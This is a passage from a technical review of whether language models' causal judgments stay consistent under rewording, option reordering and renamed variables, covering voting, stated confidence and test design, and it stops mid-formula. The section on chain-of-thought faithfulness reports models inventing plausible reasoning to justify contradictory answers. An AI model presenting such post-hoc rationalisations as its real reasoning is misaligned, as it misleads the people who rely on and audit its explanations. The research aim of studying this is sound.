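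Randomness in a model's answers can also hide an effect of wording. Suppose a model answers yes 60% of the time to one wording and 40% of the time to another. Its most common answer changes, yet two runs with different wordings disagree 52% of the time, barely more than the 48% for two runs with the same wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that noisy sampling made models that evaluate text look less sensitive to wording in this way. Paraphrasing the prompt still reduced agreement by more than random variation could explain on all four of its tasks.

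### Stable answers that depend on order

A model acting as a judge can make the same choice each time a request is repeated, yet choose differently when the responses are reordered. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on choosing the better of two responses. Repeating 96 requests changed none of its choices. Swapping the order of the two responses changed its choice in 8.7% of 1,500 comparisons from one benchmark and 28.3% of 350 from another. Paraphrasing the grading instructions changed 2 of 48 choices.

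The answer didn't change in any of the 96 repeats, so the true rate of random changes is probably below about 3%, and randomness is unlikely to explain the effect of swapping the two responses. This shows that a model can repeat itself almost perfectly while its answer depends on something that should be irrelevant, in this case the order of the responses. However, the task wasn't causal, and reordering responses isn't the same as rewording a question.

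Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that models' answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions similarly depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the four options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, compared with 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models also tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained.

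These models were therefore consistent partly because they favored options in certain positions. A model asked the same question 50 times with the options in the same order would favor the same positions each time, and its consistent answers would look like confidence in the content.

### Stable answers that are wrong

Giving the same answer repeatedly is also a weak sign that the answer is correct. Ding analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models to questions in graduate-level science and competition mathematics, each asked 50 times. Each model was right more often on questions it answered more consistently, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

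GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers but was not the most accurate. In 77% of its science results, at least 80% of its answers matched, and in 48% of those cases the most common answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

The same pattern appeared in Anthropic's newer Claude models in an exploratory check on 48 of the science questions. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated its answers more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but its most common answer was right 58% of the time, compared with 63% for Sonnet.

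Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 additional samples. Among the Qwen and Llama models they tested, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models. A user of a larger model would therefore see fewer mistakes, but repeating the question would expose a smaller share of them.

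The researchers then tried to detect the errors automatically. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as less trustworthy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors.

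Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors for their lack of variation, which partly explains that failure. But methods that don't compare samples also did worse. Scores based on the answer's probability fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63. This fits the medical-sentence test by Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues, where a model that did little better than guessing usually gave its chosen answer a probability above 95%.

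### What stated confidence adds

Newer models can be quite good at estimating how likely their answers are to be right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 trivia questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. On the 99 questions kept for the analysis, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three more samples.

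These scores are rough because DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet only eight. All three extra samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's cases and two of Sonnet's, so someone who trusted unanimous answers would have accepted six of the 17 mistakes.

Meyer and colleagues also reworded the request for a confidence score while keeping the question and answer fixed. One version asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. The scores changed by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, depending on the model and the version, and 4.0% to 9.1% of them crossed 0.8. If a system sent answers scoring below 0.8 to a human reviewer, the wording of the request would therefore affect which answers were reviewed.

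The study didn't reword the trivia questions themselves. A good confidence score might still give some warning if it tends to be lower for answers that rewording would change. However, asking a model about the loose cable only in the active voice doesn't prompt it to compare its answer with the one it would give in the passive. Without misreporting its confidence, it could give 97% for its answer to one question and 92% for the opposite answer to the other.

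### Majority voting and shared errors

Majority voting uses a model's consistency across repeated runs to choose an answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve each problem many times and kept the most common final answer. Voting over 40 solutions per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

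The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning agree more often than incorrect ones do. This makes sense for arithmetic, where a problem has many possible wrong totals but only one right one. But a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so all incorrect lines of reasoning end in the same answer.

Taking the majority answer from more samples makes the answer the prompt already favours more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. Suppose each sample is independently wrong 40% of the time. The majority of five samples is then wrong 32% of the time, and the majority of 41 about 10%. If each sample is wrong 60% of the time, those figures become 68% and about 90%.

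Taking a majority vote would make the contradiction about the fire worse. Single answers to the active and passive questions agree 11% of the time. With 11 samples per question, the majority answer would almost always be yes in the active voice but would be yes less than once in 10,000 attempts in the passive, so the two majority answers would hardly ever agree.

A further problem is that some causal tasks have several correct answers. Suppose income affects both exercise and diet, and diet and exercise both affect heart attacks. To isolate the effect of exercise, a researcher can compare people with the same income, the same diet, or both. Each choice removes the misleading association that income and diet create.

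Now suppose 60% of a model's samples give one of these choices, 20% each, while the other 40% wrongly say that no adjustment is necessary. Most samples are correct, but the wrong answer gets the most votes. In general, if correct answers make up a share $\rho$ of the samples, divided equally among $M$ versions, and all the errors agree, the wrong answer tends to win when

$$\frac{\rho}{M} < 1-\rho$$

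In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Mistral models on 126 questions about causal graphs, each with more than one correct answer. They took eight samples per question. In 39% of the sets of eight samples that contained at least one correct answer, a wrong answer got more votes than any other.

CALVER, an alternative to voting, uses a program to check each sample against the rules of causal graphs and returns the one that passes the most checks. On the same samples, CALVER was right 42.1% of the time, compared with about 31% for voting. Asking another language model to judge the samples, or using the original model's confidence, did no better than voting. In a separate test with one Qwen model, increasing the number of samples from 16 to 32 raised CALVER's accuracy from 51.6% to 57.9%, while voting stayed at 32.5%.

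In these tests, CALVER had the correct causal graph and applied the same rule used to grade the answers, which gave it a considerable advantage. But it also helped when the models had to construct the graph themselves from a text, raising accuracy from 33.3% to 50.9% on natural-sounding stories.

Vaidya and colleagues found that when a text states its causal links clearly, extracting one graph and letting a program solve the problem works better than checking each sample. Checking each sample became competitive only when the text was harder to interpret. Similarly, Yamin and colleagues' program answered correctly from GPT-4o's graph where the model's own answers contradicted that graph.

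A question such as "Did the loose cable cause the fire?" has one correct answer, so correct votes can't be split among different answers. The only remaining problem is that votes can share the same error. Taking more votes wouldn't fix that, and neither would a program that receives the wrong graph.

### Plausible reasoning for contradictory answers

Reading a model's reasoning can miss contradictions that comparing its answers would reveal. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used 4,834 pairs of comparisons, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in which exactly one answer should be yes. For some pairs, some models gave convincing arguments for yes to both questions or no to both.

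In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it often argued that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second.

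The variance formula applies here if each answer counts as a vote for which place is further south. If every response other than "no" counts as a yes, the model favoured the salt flat 99% of the time in one order and 37% in the other. About 44% of the variance comes from the question's word order. Unlike the invented answers about the fire, the answers to one of these questions look mixed even when the question is repeated without rewording.

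The researchers ran every question ten times on 15 models and a base model without chat training. They counted a pair of questions only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched a broader bias towards yes or no on similar questions. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, with 13.49% of pairs counted. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had 0.04%, or two pairs.

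The criteria are strict, so these rates leave out many weaker inconsistencies and aren't flip rates. More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its reasoning limit increased from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. With the smaller limit, it declined to answer some questions for lack of information, but with the larger one it invented reasons to answer yes or no.

Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that a model often leans towards yes or no before it reasons, then finds arguments to match. For example, models sometimes gave different release dates for the same film, which allowed them to give the same answer to opposite questions. The researchers also found signs of this bias in the models' internal activity before any reasoning began. But they acknowledge that a different wording may instead lead the model to recall different facts, which then determine its answer.

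These are comparisons rather than causal questions. Two films can't each be longer than the other, but in a feedback loop two things can each cause the other, so yes is the correct answer in both directions. Even so, with causal judgments too, sensible reasoning behind one answer doesn't show what the model would argue if someone reversed the question.

### Estimating uncertainty from several wordings

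If the wording affects the answer, one remedy is to ask the question in several wordings and see how much the answers vary. Yang and Chen (2024) tried this in *Just rephrase it!* with models whose probabilities aren't available, and estimated uncertainty better than their baseline method did.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether the improvement came from the new wordings or just from having more answers. They gave GPT-3.5 a fixed number of samples per question and either spent them all on one wording or spread them over several. The table shows how well the variation in the answers predicted errors, measured by AUROC as a percentage:

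| Samples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six of one wording | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| One of each of six wordings | 84.9 | 69.6 |
| Twelve of one wording | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| Two of each of six wordings | 86.4 | 72.0 |

Six samples, one for each of six wordings, predicted errors slightly better than twelve samples of one wording. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and both tests use factual questions, so the size of the gain may differ for causal judgments from current systems.

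The gain also varied between models. Spreading 12 samples over six wordings raised the TriviaQA score of Llama 2's chat version from 79.2 to 83.6, but the base version's score rose only from 87.5 to 88.1. Cox and colleagues suggest that the training that turns a base model into a chatbot makes it more sensitive to wording.

They supported this with a ratio that measures how much of the variation in answers comes from wording. The ratio was higher for the chat model, but the formula gives 50% to any question whose answers don't vary. When most other questions have lower ratios, a model that repeats its answers more often looks more sensitive to wording. With two samples of each of six wordings, the chat model's ratio was only about one percentage point higher, and even a model insensitive to wording should score about 50%. The difference in error prediction is therefore stronger evidence for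 their suggestion than the ratio is.

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases to produce a list of possible answers instead of a single one. The list is long enough to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, so a shorter list means less uncertainty. With ordinary methods for building such lists, a paraphrase can change the list or make it longer.

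The researchers trained a small network to estimate the probability of each answer from the model's internal activity, then combined its estimates across paraphrases. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, this produced lists of possible answers up to two to four times shorter than those from the model's raw probabilities. Most of that reduction came from the small network, while the paraphrases mainly made the lists more stable when the wording changed.

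The choice of paraphrases matters for causal questions because some rewordings keep the cause and effect in the same order. "Did the loose cable cause the fire?", "Did the loose cable start the fire?" and "Did the loose cable lead to the fire?" all name the cable first. A model that is sensitive to this order could give the same answer to all three, and its uncertainty would look low until someone reworded the question to name the fire first.

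## How to measure whether causal judgments survive rewording

A good test of rewording has to vary the order of mention on purpose. It also needs some questions whose correct answer is no, so that a model can't pass by always saying yes. One way to build such a test is this:

1. Choose relations with a clear direction, preferably between particular events, such as one fire and its cause.
2. Write several wordings of each question, with different verbs, voices and orders of mention.
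3. Have people confirm that the wordings mean the same, before anyone sees a model's answers.
4. Add reversed pairs and pairs of unrelated events.
5. Run each prompt several times to see how often the answer changes by itself.
6. Compare the changes between wordings with that noise level.

Active and passive sentences can differ in meaning when they describe whole kinds of things, and asking about particular events avoids this problem. Including pairs of unrelated events helps separate a bias toward answering yes from a reliance on association. If a model answers yes when asked whether the loose cable caused last week's rain, it will probably answer yes to anything. If it answers no to that question but yes when asked whether the fire caused the loose cable, it is more likely to be responding to association.

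### Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

A change that looks harmless can alter the correct answer. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested whether models that accept images change their answers when options, documents or images are reordered. In one collection, 52 of the 70 sampled questions referred to images by position. If a question is about the first image, swapping the images changes the question, so the main results exclude these items.

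Language models can help check rewritten questions against the originals. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studied models' decisions rather than their causal judgments, used GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash to make this comparison separately for each rewrite. The study dropped any rewrite that either model flagged, and it didn't use the tested models' answers to decide which rewrites to keep. Choosing wordings after seeing the answers can make a model look more robust or more fragile than it is.

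The researchers ran each of the 262 remaining rewrites four times and found no reliable change in four models' average behaviour. They limit this conclusion to the rewrites they tested, and it applies only to averages. Human checks are still worthwhile, because a model used as a judge may misread a sentence the same way the model under test does.

### Separating voice from order of mention

The usual active and passive questions differ in both voice and order. A third question separates the two:

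| Question | Voice | Named first |
|---|---|---|
| Did the loose cable cause the fire? | active | cause |
| Was the fire caused by the loose cable? | passive | effect |
| Did the fire result from the loose cable? | active | effect |

The two active questions differ in order, and the two that name the fire first differ in voice. But "result from" also uses a different verb from "cause", and a model might answer yes to it less often for that reason alone. "Did the loose cable result in the fire?" is a closer match for the "result from" question, because the two share a verb and a voice and differ only in order and preposition. Adding verbs such as "lead to" and "stem from" makes the outcome less likely to depend on one odd phrase.

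A logistic model can then estimate each influence separately. As before, let $m$ be the margin between yes and no, so that

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} \qquad\qquad m = \beta_0 + \beta_D D + \beta_O O + \beta_V V$$

| Variable | +1 | −1 | What its coefficient measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ (direction) | question states the true direction | question reverses it | how well the model tells a causal claim from its reverse |
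| $O$ (order) | true cause named first | true effect named first | pull towards yes when the true cause comes first |
| $V$ (voice) | passive | active | general preference for one voice |

The constant $\beta_0$ measures the model's tendency to say yes regardless of direction, order and voice. For related events, it combines a general bias toward yes with the association between the events, so the unrelated pairs need a separate constant. A perfectly robust model would have $\beta_O$ and $\beta_V$ at zero and a large $\beta_D$.

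In the earlier example of a model with a weak preference for naming the true cause first, $\beta_0$ is 1.05, $\beta_D$ is 0.95, $\beta_O$ is 0.4 and $\beta_V$ is 0. Moving the true cause from second place to first raises the margin by 0.8, which multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.2. Now imagine a second model that ignores order but follows direction less well in the passive, where direction moves its margin by 0.55 instead of 1.35. The margins are:

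| Question (A causes B) | Model influenced by order | Model that handles passives poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Does A cause B? | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Is B caused by A? | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Does B cause A? | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Is A caused by B? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does B result from A? | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Does A result from B? | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The two models give identical answers to the usual four questions, however many times a researcher asks them, because $O$ always equals $-D \times V$ in those questions. An effect of order therefore looks exactly like trouble with passives, and only the "result from" questions distinguish the two models. Repeating the climate experiment would leave this ambiguity even if researchers counted each kind of flip separately.

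Real questions also vary in difficulty, so the statistical model needs a separate constant for each pair of events. The effect of order may vary too, if the training text usually mentions some causes first and others last. Paruchuri and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version, based on the statistics of exam marking, with terms for each language model's ability, each question's difficulty, the average effect of an ordering, and how much a question's results vary between orderings.

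### How often answers change by themselves

To measure noise, researchers repeat the same prompt as many times as they vary it. The number of runs matters. If a model says yes to a prompt with probability $p$, then the chance of seeing both answers in $K$ runs is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

If a model gives its usual answer with probability $p = 0.95$ on each run, the chance that the runs don't all agree is about 10% for two runs and 27% for six. Comparing six wordings with only two repeats of the original would therefore show a large effect of wording even if wording had no effect.

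Paruchuri and colleagues tried six orderings of each item and counted an item as flipped if any answer differed from the others. For some tests with Google's Gemini models, they also ran the original ordering six times. They set the temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero, but the answers still varied:

| Test | Model | Same order six times | Six orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
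| Medical images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| Medical images | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Medical text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| Medical text | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% | 6 points |

Most of Flash's 14% on medical images is noise, but without the repeats, all of it would look like the effect of order. Subtracting the noise gives only an estimate of the effect of order, because reordering could also change how noisy an answer is.

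The full audit in May 2026 covered 18 models and 12 datasets in more than 400,000 trials. Averaged over five kinds of reordering, the flip rate was 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 62% for the smallest open model, the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. More capable models flipped less, with a rank correlation of about −0.95. But the repeats covered only the two Gemini models, so the other models' rates include an unknown amount of noise.

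The questions weren't causal, and newer models have since come out. The design would apply directly to causal judgments, with different wordings instead of different orderings.

The audit also tested whether disagreement between a model's replies could serve as a warning. It asked each question twice and withheld the answer if the two replies differed. This left 79.7% of questions answered, and 64.8% of those answers were correct, compared with 62.9% when the model answered everything. On text questions, the method caught between 47% and 80% of the items whose answers flipped at least once across six orderings. Asking the model to restate the evidence in a standard form before answering was less dependable. It cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18% on medical text but left it at 29% on visual mathematics.

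### Four scores for the same answers

Suppose a model answers 100 causal questions in the active and the passive voice:

| | Passive: yes | Passive: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Active: yes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Active: no** | 7 | 3 |

The flip rate is 12% because 12 answers change, 5 in one direction and 7 in the other. The flips are nearly balanced, so there is little sign that the passive makes the model more or less likely to answer yes. If flips in the two directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 7 would occur about 77% of the time.

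Accuracy on whole sets of wordings, or set accuracy, is the share of items that a model gets right in every wording. Worst-wording accuracy is its accuracy on whichever single wording gives it the most trouble. If $c_{iw}$ is 1 when the answer to item $i$ in wording $w$ is correct and 0 otherwise, then for $N$ items

$$\text{set accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_w c_{iw} \qquad\qquad \text{worst-wording accuracy} = \min_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{iw}$$

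If the correct answer is always yes, the model scores 90% in the active and 92% in the passive. Its worst-wording accuracy is 90%, but its set accuracy is only 85%, because it gets some items wrong only in the passive. If the 100 items are instead reversed pairs, so the correct answer is always no, the same answers give a set accuracy of 3%. The flip rate is still 12%, because it doesn't depend on which answers are right.

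Adding wordings to a test can lower set accuracy but never raise it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which generates paraphrases to test factual answers, separately counts the questions that fail under one paraphrase and those that fail under at least one of five. If each paraphrase independently made 5% of answers fail, 23% would fail under at least one of the five. A person who asks once faces the 5% risk, while a company that wants an answer to hold however its customers phrase the question faces the 23%.

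Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of answers agree beyond what their yes-rates alone would produce. The model says yes 90 times in the active and 92 times in the passive. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would still agree on

$$p_e = 0.90 \times 0.92 + 0.10 \times 0.08 = 0.836$$

or 83.6% of items. The observed agreement $p_o$ is 88%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.27$$

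where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement of 88% sounds reassuring, but most of it comes from the model saying yes so often. A model that said yes to 44 items in both voices, no to 44 in both and changed its answer on 12 would have the same flip rate and a kappa of 0.76.

Kappa is unstable when one answer is rare. If one of the three items with two noes had received two yeses instead, agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would fall from 0.27 to 0.19. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.57 for the original kappa, so 100 items like these are too few for a firm conclusion. Kappa is undefined for a model that always answers yes, because the formula divides zero by zero.

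### Tests in which the answer should change

A model that always answers yes passes any test that checks only whether answers stay the same. Reversed pairs, which swap cause and effect, detect this model, but if all the questions are in the active voice, they would miss a model that relies entirely on order of mention. Neither model can answer all four of the usual questions correctly, and random guessing would do so one time in 16.

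Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, built 49 pairs of prompts that give the same evidence, word for word, but ask different causal questions. In one example, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before one group received a treatment. These trends support comparing the groups to find the treatment's effect on sixth-grade mathematics, but they are not evidence about ninth-grade mathematics. Each prompt has four possible labels: the evidence favours the condition in question, challenges it, leaves it unresolved, or concerns a different question.

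Two reviewers who hadn't seen the intended labels agreed on 95 of the 98 prompts. In 45 of the 49 pairs, both reviewers gave both prompts the intended label. A rewording test needs this kind of check too.

A pair counts as correct only if the labels for both prompts are right. Qwen2.5-7B's highest-scoring option was right for both prompts in four pairs, and random guessing among the four labels would average about three. But when Kong and Li trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, it got 21 pairs right. Classifiers for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B got 21 and 18. Scoring prompts one at a time would have made the Qwen2.5 classifier look considerably better, because it was right on 68% of single prompts but 43% of pairs.

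The classifiers had the advantage of learning from 144 labelled examples, while the model answered without any. A classifier trained on the same examples but given only the model's scores for the four options got eight pairs right, so training explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. Kong and Li caution that information a classifier can find inside a model may not affect the model's answers.

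*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap for causal direction. One check used 80 questions whose correct answers go against common sense, in four English phrasings and one Chinese phrasing. For each phrasing, the researchers trained a separate classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity. Every classifier was at least 95% accurate, beating the model's own yes/no answers by at least 34 percentage points in English and by 26 in Chinese. Because the classifiers were trained separately, their high scores don't by themselves show that the model represents direction the same way in each phrasing. The scores do suggest that the model can answer wrongly even when its internal activity contains the right answer.

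### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests what a model learns from training by using pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the monsoon causes both umbrella sales and traffic jams. One question asks whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and the answer is no. The other asks whether the monsoon causes both, and the answer is yes. One question from each pair went into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would get every test question wrong.

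Other sets of events had different causal graphs, which reversed the correct answers, so a model couldn't succeed by learning that one question form always gets a yes. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, in three ways and tested each version on 1,000 questions for each causal pattern:

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
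| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning gradually removed | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

In the last method, training gradually stops rewarding the model for reproducing the reasoning, starting with the earliest words, but always rewards the correct answer.

Training on answers alone barely helped, which is consistent with the models learning very little from the answers. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the result to reliance on similar wording, but a model that mainly copied answers from similar questions would score far below 50%, and no model scored that low.

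Training with reasoning helped much more, though the pairing may have made the test easier. If the training question about umbrella sales comes with an explanation that the monsoon accounts for the connection, the model has nearly all the information it needs to answer the test question. It could also learn that the second question about any three events gets the opposite answer from the first. Testing on events that never appeared in training would rule out both possibilities.

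The researchers also put the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points for the model trained on full reasoning and by 9.2 points for the model trained with the reasoning gradually removed. Irrelevant text in training can therefore lower accuracy, but this experiment doesn't test rewording, because it changed the training examples. *CausalFlip* includes two phrasings, a question and a statement to judge, but it uses different events for each, so it can't show whether rephrasing a single item flips the answer.

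### Changing the names of causes and effects

A test can also keep the sentence and change the names of the events. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, an early benchmark that did this. Each item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then gives a causal claim that the model must accept or reject. For example, if A and B are independent but both correlate with C, and there are no other variables, then A must be a cause of C.

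Models that the researchers had fine-tuned on over 200,000 such items did very well until the wording changed. The scores are F1 values, here out of 100:

| Fine-tuned model | Original test | Claim paraphrased | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.0 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

The renaming only reversed the alphabet, so A became Z and B became Y. After this change, 91% of the indirect-cause claims RoBERTa accepted were still valid, but it accepted only 30% of the valid ones. F1 matters here because most claims in the test are invalid, so a program that rejected every claim would be 84.8% accurate but have an F1 of zero.

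These models are old, and they had learned from items written with a few fixed templates. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 scored only 29.1 on the original test. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports that the newer reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reached 66.3 and 64.6. That is a large improvement, but these scores are for the original wording, so they don't show how the newer models cope with paraphrases or new names.

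Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced meaningful words with placeholders, so that "smoking" might become X1 and "cancer" X2. They tested 14 openly available models, five with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion or more. The table shows average accuracy for the nine larger ones:

| Benchmark | Original words | Placeholders | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, questions about interventions | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 points |
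| CRASS, what-if questions | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 points |
| e-CARE, everyday causes and effects | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.1 points |

Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning without familiar words. The larger drops don't support that conclusion well. On CRASS and e-CARE, the method replaces every noun, and everyday causal questions depend on what the nouns mean. Suppose a child falls ill after eating nuts, and the options are "the child had an allergy" and "the child had a bicycle". With placeholders, the options become "the X1 had an X3" and "the X1 had an X4", and causal reasoning can't determine which is right. The replacement removes information as well as familiar words, so these questions fail the third step of a sound test.

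CLadder is better suited to placeholders, because each question states the probabilities needed to answer it. With placeholders, the five smaller models dropped an average of 7.6 points on questions about interventions but close to zero on questions about plain statistical association. The change also varied by topic, from a drop of 21.3 points for stories about vaccines to a gain of 8.8 points for stories about water. This suggests that stored knowledge had been helping with familiar topics.

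Some of the CLadder questions changed meaning too. The paper prints three examples in which Qwen2.5-14B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and two of them are faulty. In the first, the original question is whether taking all the assigned drugs increases the chance of freckles. In the placeholder version, freckles are X3 in the statistics, but the question is about X2, which stands for "treatment". In the second, "drinking coffee" becomes "X2 coffee" in the question, while the statistics still describe people who "drink coffee", so the reader has to guess what X2 means. The model's confidence in its wrong answers to these two questions was only 53% and 55%, which seems reasonable given how garbled they were.

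Three examples can't show how common such faults are, and the researchers chose these because the model's confidence fell the most on them. The simplest remedy would be to have people check a random sample of the rewritten questions, then recalculate the drop without the faulty ones.

As a control, the researchers ran the five smaller models on CLadder questions that already used invented words, and the drop almost vanished. That fits their explanation but is weak evidence, because the models' accuracy was already too low to fall much. On questions about interventions, Qwen2.5-7B answered no to every one, Mistral-7B answered yes to 92%, and the other three models scored near chance.

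A study of robustness should report accuracy on each wording as well as the difference between them, because the difference can shrink without the model becoming more robust. When Yu and Zhou told the five smaller models to write out the causal graph and the intervention before answering, the average drop in accuracy from the original words to placeholders shrank from 7.0 to 3.8 points. But the models got worse at both versions. Their accuracy fell from 62.6% to 57.2% with the original words and from 55.6% to 53.4% with placeholders.

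## What training, prompting and stronger models do to the weakness

A useful remedy must make a model's answers consistent across wordings while keeping them correct, even for wordings the remedy's designers never tested. Some researchers have tried extra training, and others have used prompts that make a model check its own answers. Newer models may need less help.

### Training a model to ignore the order of statements

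"A causes B, B causes C" and "B causes C, A causes B" describe the same causal graph, so a model should draw the same conclusions from both. *Selective Enforcement of Order-Invariant Causal Reasoning in Language Models* introduces the Textual Causal Invariance Test (TCIT), which tests only this requirement. Phi-3, a small open model that Microsoft released in 2024, scored 59%, a little better than guessing. Light training that penalized order-dependent preferences and reinforced order-independent reasoning raised its score to 98%, and the model did no worse on other tests meant to catch side effects.

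A simple penalty shows why such training needs both parts. This one is an illustration and not the paper's own formula. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two prompts with the same statements in different orders, and let $m$ be the margin between yes and no:

$$\text{penalty} = \big(m(x) - m(x')\big)^2$$

If the margins are 1.2 and −0.4, the model answers yes to one prompt and no to the other, and the penalty is 2.56. Training could cut the penalty to 0.01 by moving the margins to either 0.5 and 0.4 or −0.5 and −0.4. Unless training also rewards correct answers, the model could learn to give the same wrong answer to both prompts.

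The rise from 59% to 98% shows that Phi-3, a small model, can learn to ignore order in this format, so its original failure was not a hard limit. It is much weaker evidence about other formats, because the training targeted the same fault that the test measures. The gain may not carry over to them, since models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause did much worse on paraphrased claims.

The paper's example also reorders whole statements, which changes the order of narration, but each statement still names its cause first. A model could learn to handle this perfectly and still use a position heuristic within a sentence. Replacing "A causes B" with "B is caused by A" in half the items would show whether the training had reduced that habit too. Mixing the two orders in Llama 2's training sentences partly reduced it.

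The more interesting result comes from the CLadder benchmark, which sorts its questions into three levels, or rungs:

| Rung | Type of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Association | Do patients who take the drug recover more often? |
| 2 | Intervention | Would giving everyone the drug raise the recovery rate? |
| 3 | Counterfactual | Would this patient, who took the drug and recovered, have recovered without it? |

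After the order training, Phi-3's accuracy on rung 3 of CLadder improved by a statistically significant amount and got no worse on the other two rungs, even though the model had no training on CLadder. This is some evidence that the order training taught the model more than the format of one test. The gain on rung 3 also fits the paper's observation that models are especially prone to order effects when they reason about hypothetical outcomes.

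A statistically significant gain can still be small, particularly on a large benchmark. Higher accuracy on CLadder also doesn't show that order matters less there after training. Testing that would require shuffling the statements in each CLadder question and comparing the flip rates before and after training.

Narrow training doesn't always carry over to related problems. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, researchers trained Qwen models to imitate stronger models' reasoning on counterfactual questions about computer code. The models got better at problems like those in training and worse at less similar ones, such as counterfactual mathematics problems. The comparison with Phi-3 is loose, since imitating worked solutions is different from removing one inconsistency, but the result shows why it matters to test trained models on unfamiliar problems.

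### Changing a question and changing it back

Double counterfactual consistency is a check that a model can run on itself without anyone supplying the correct answer. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, have a model go through three steps:

1. Answer the original question.
2. Change something in the question and answer the new version.
3. Undo the change and answer again.

Take a baker who makes 12 loaves and sells 5, leaving 7. The model might change the number sold to 8, which leaves 4, and then change it back to 5, which should leave 7 again. The check compares only the first answer with the third. If $\hat Y$ is the first answer to the original question $Q$ and $\hat Y'$ is the answer after the change and its reversal, then

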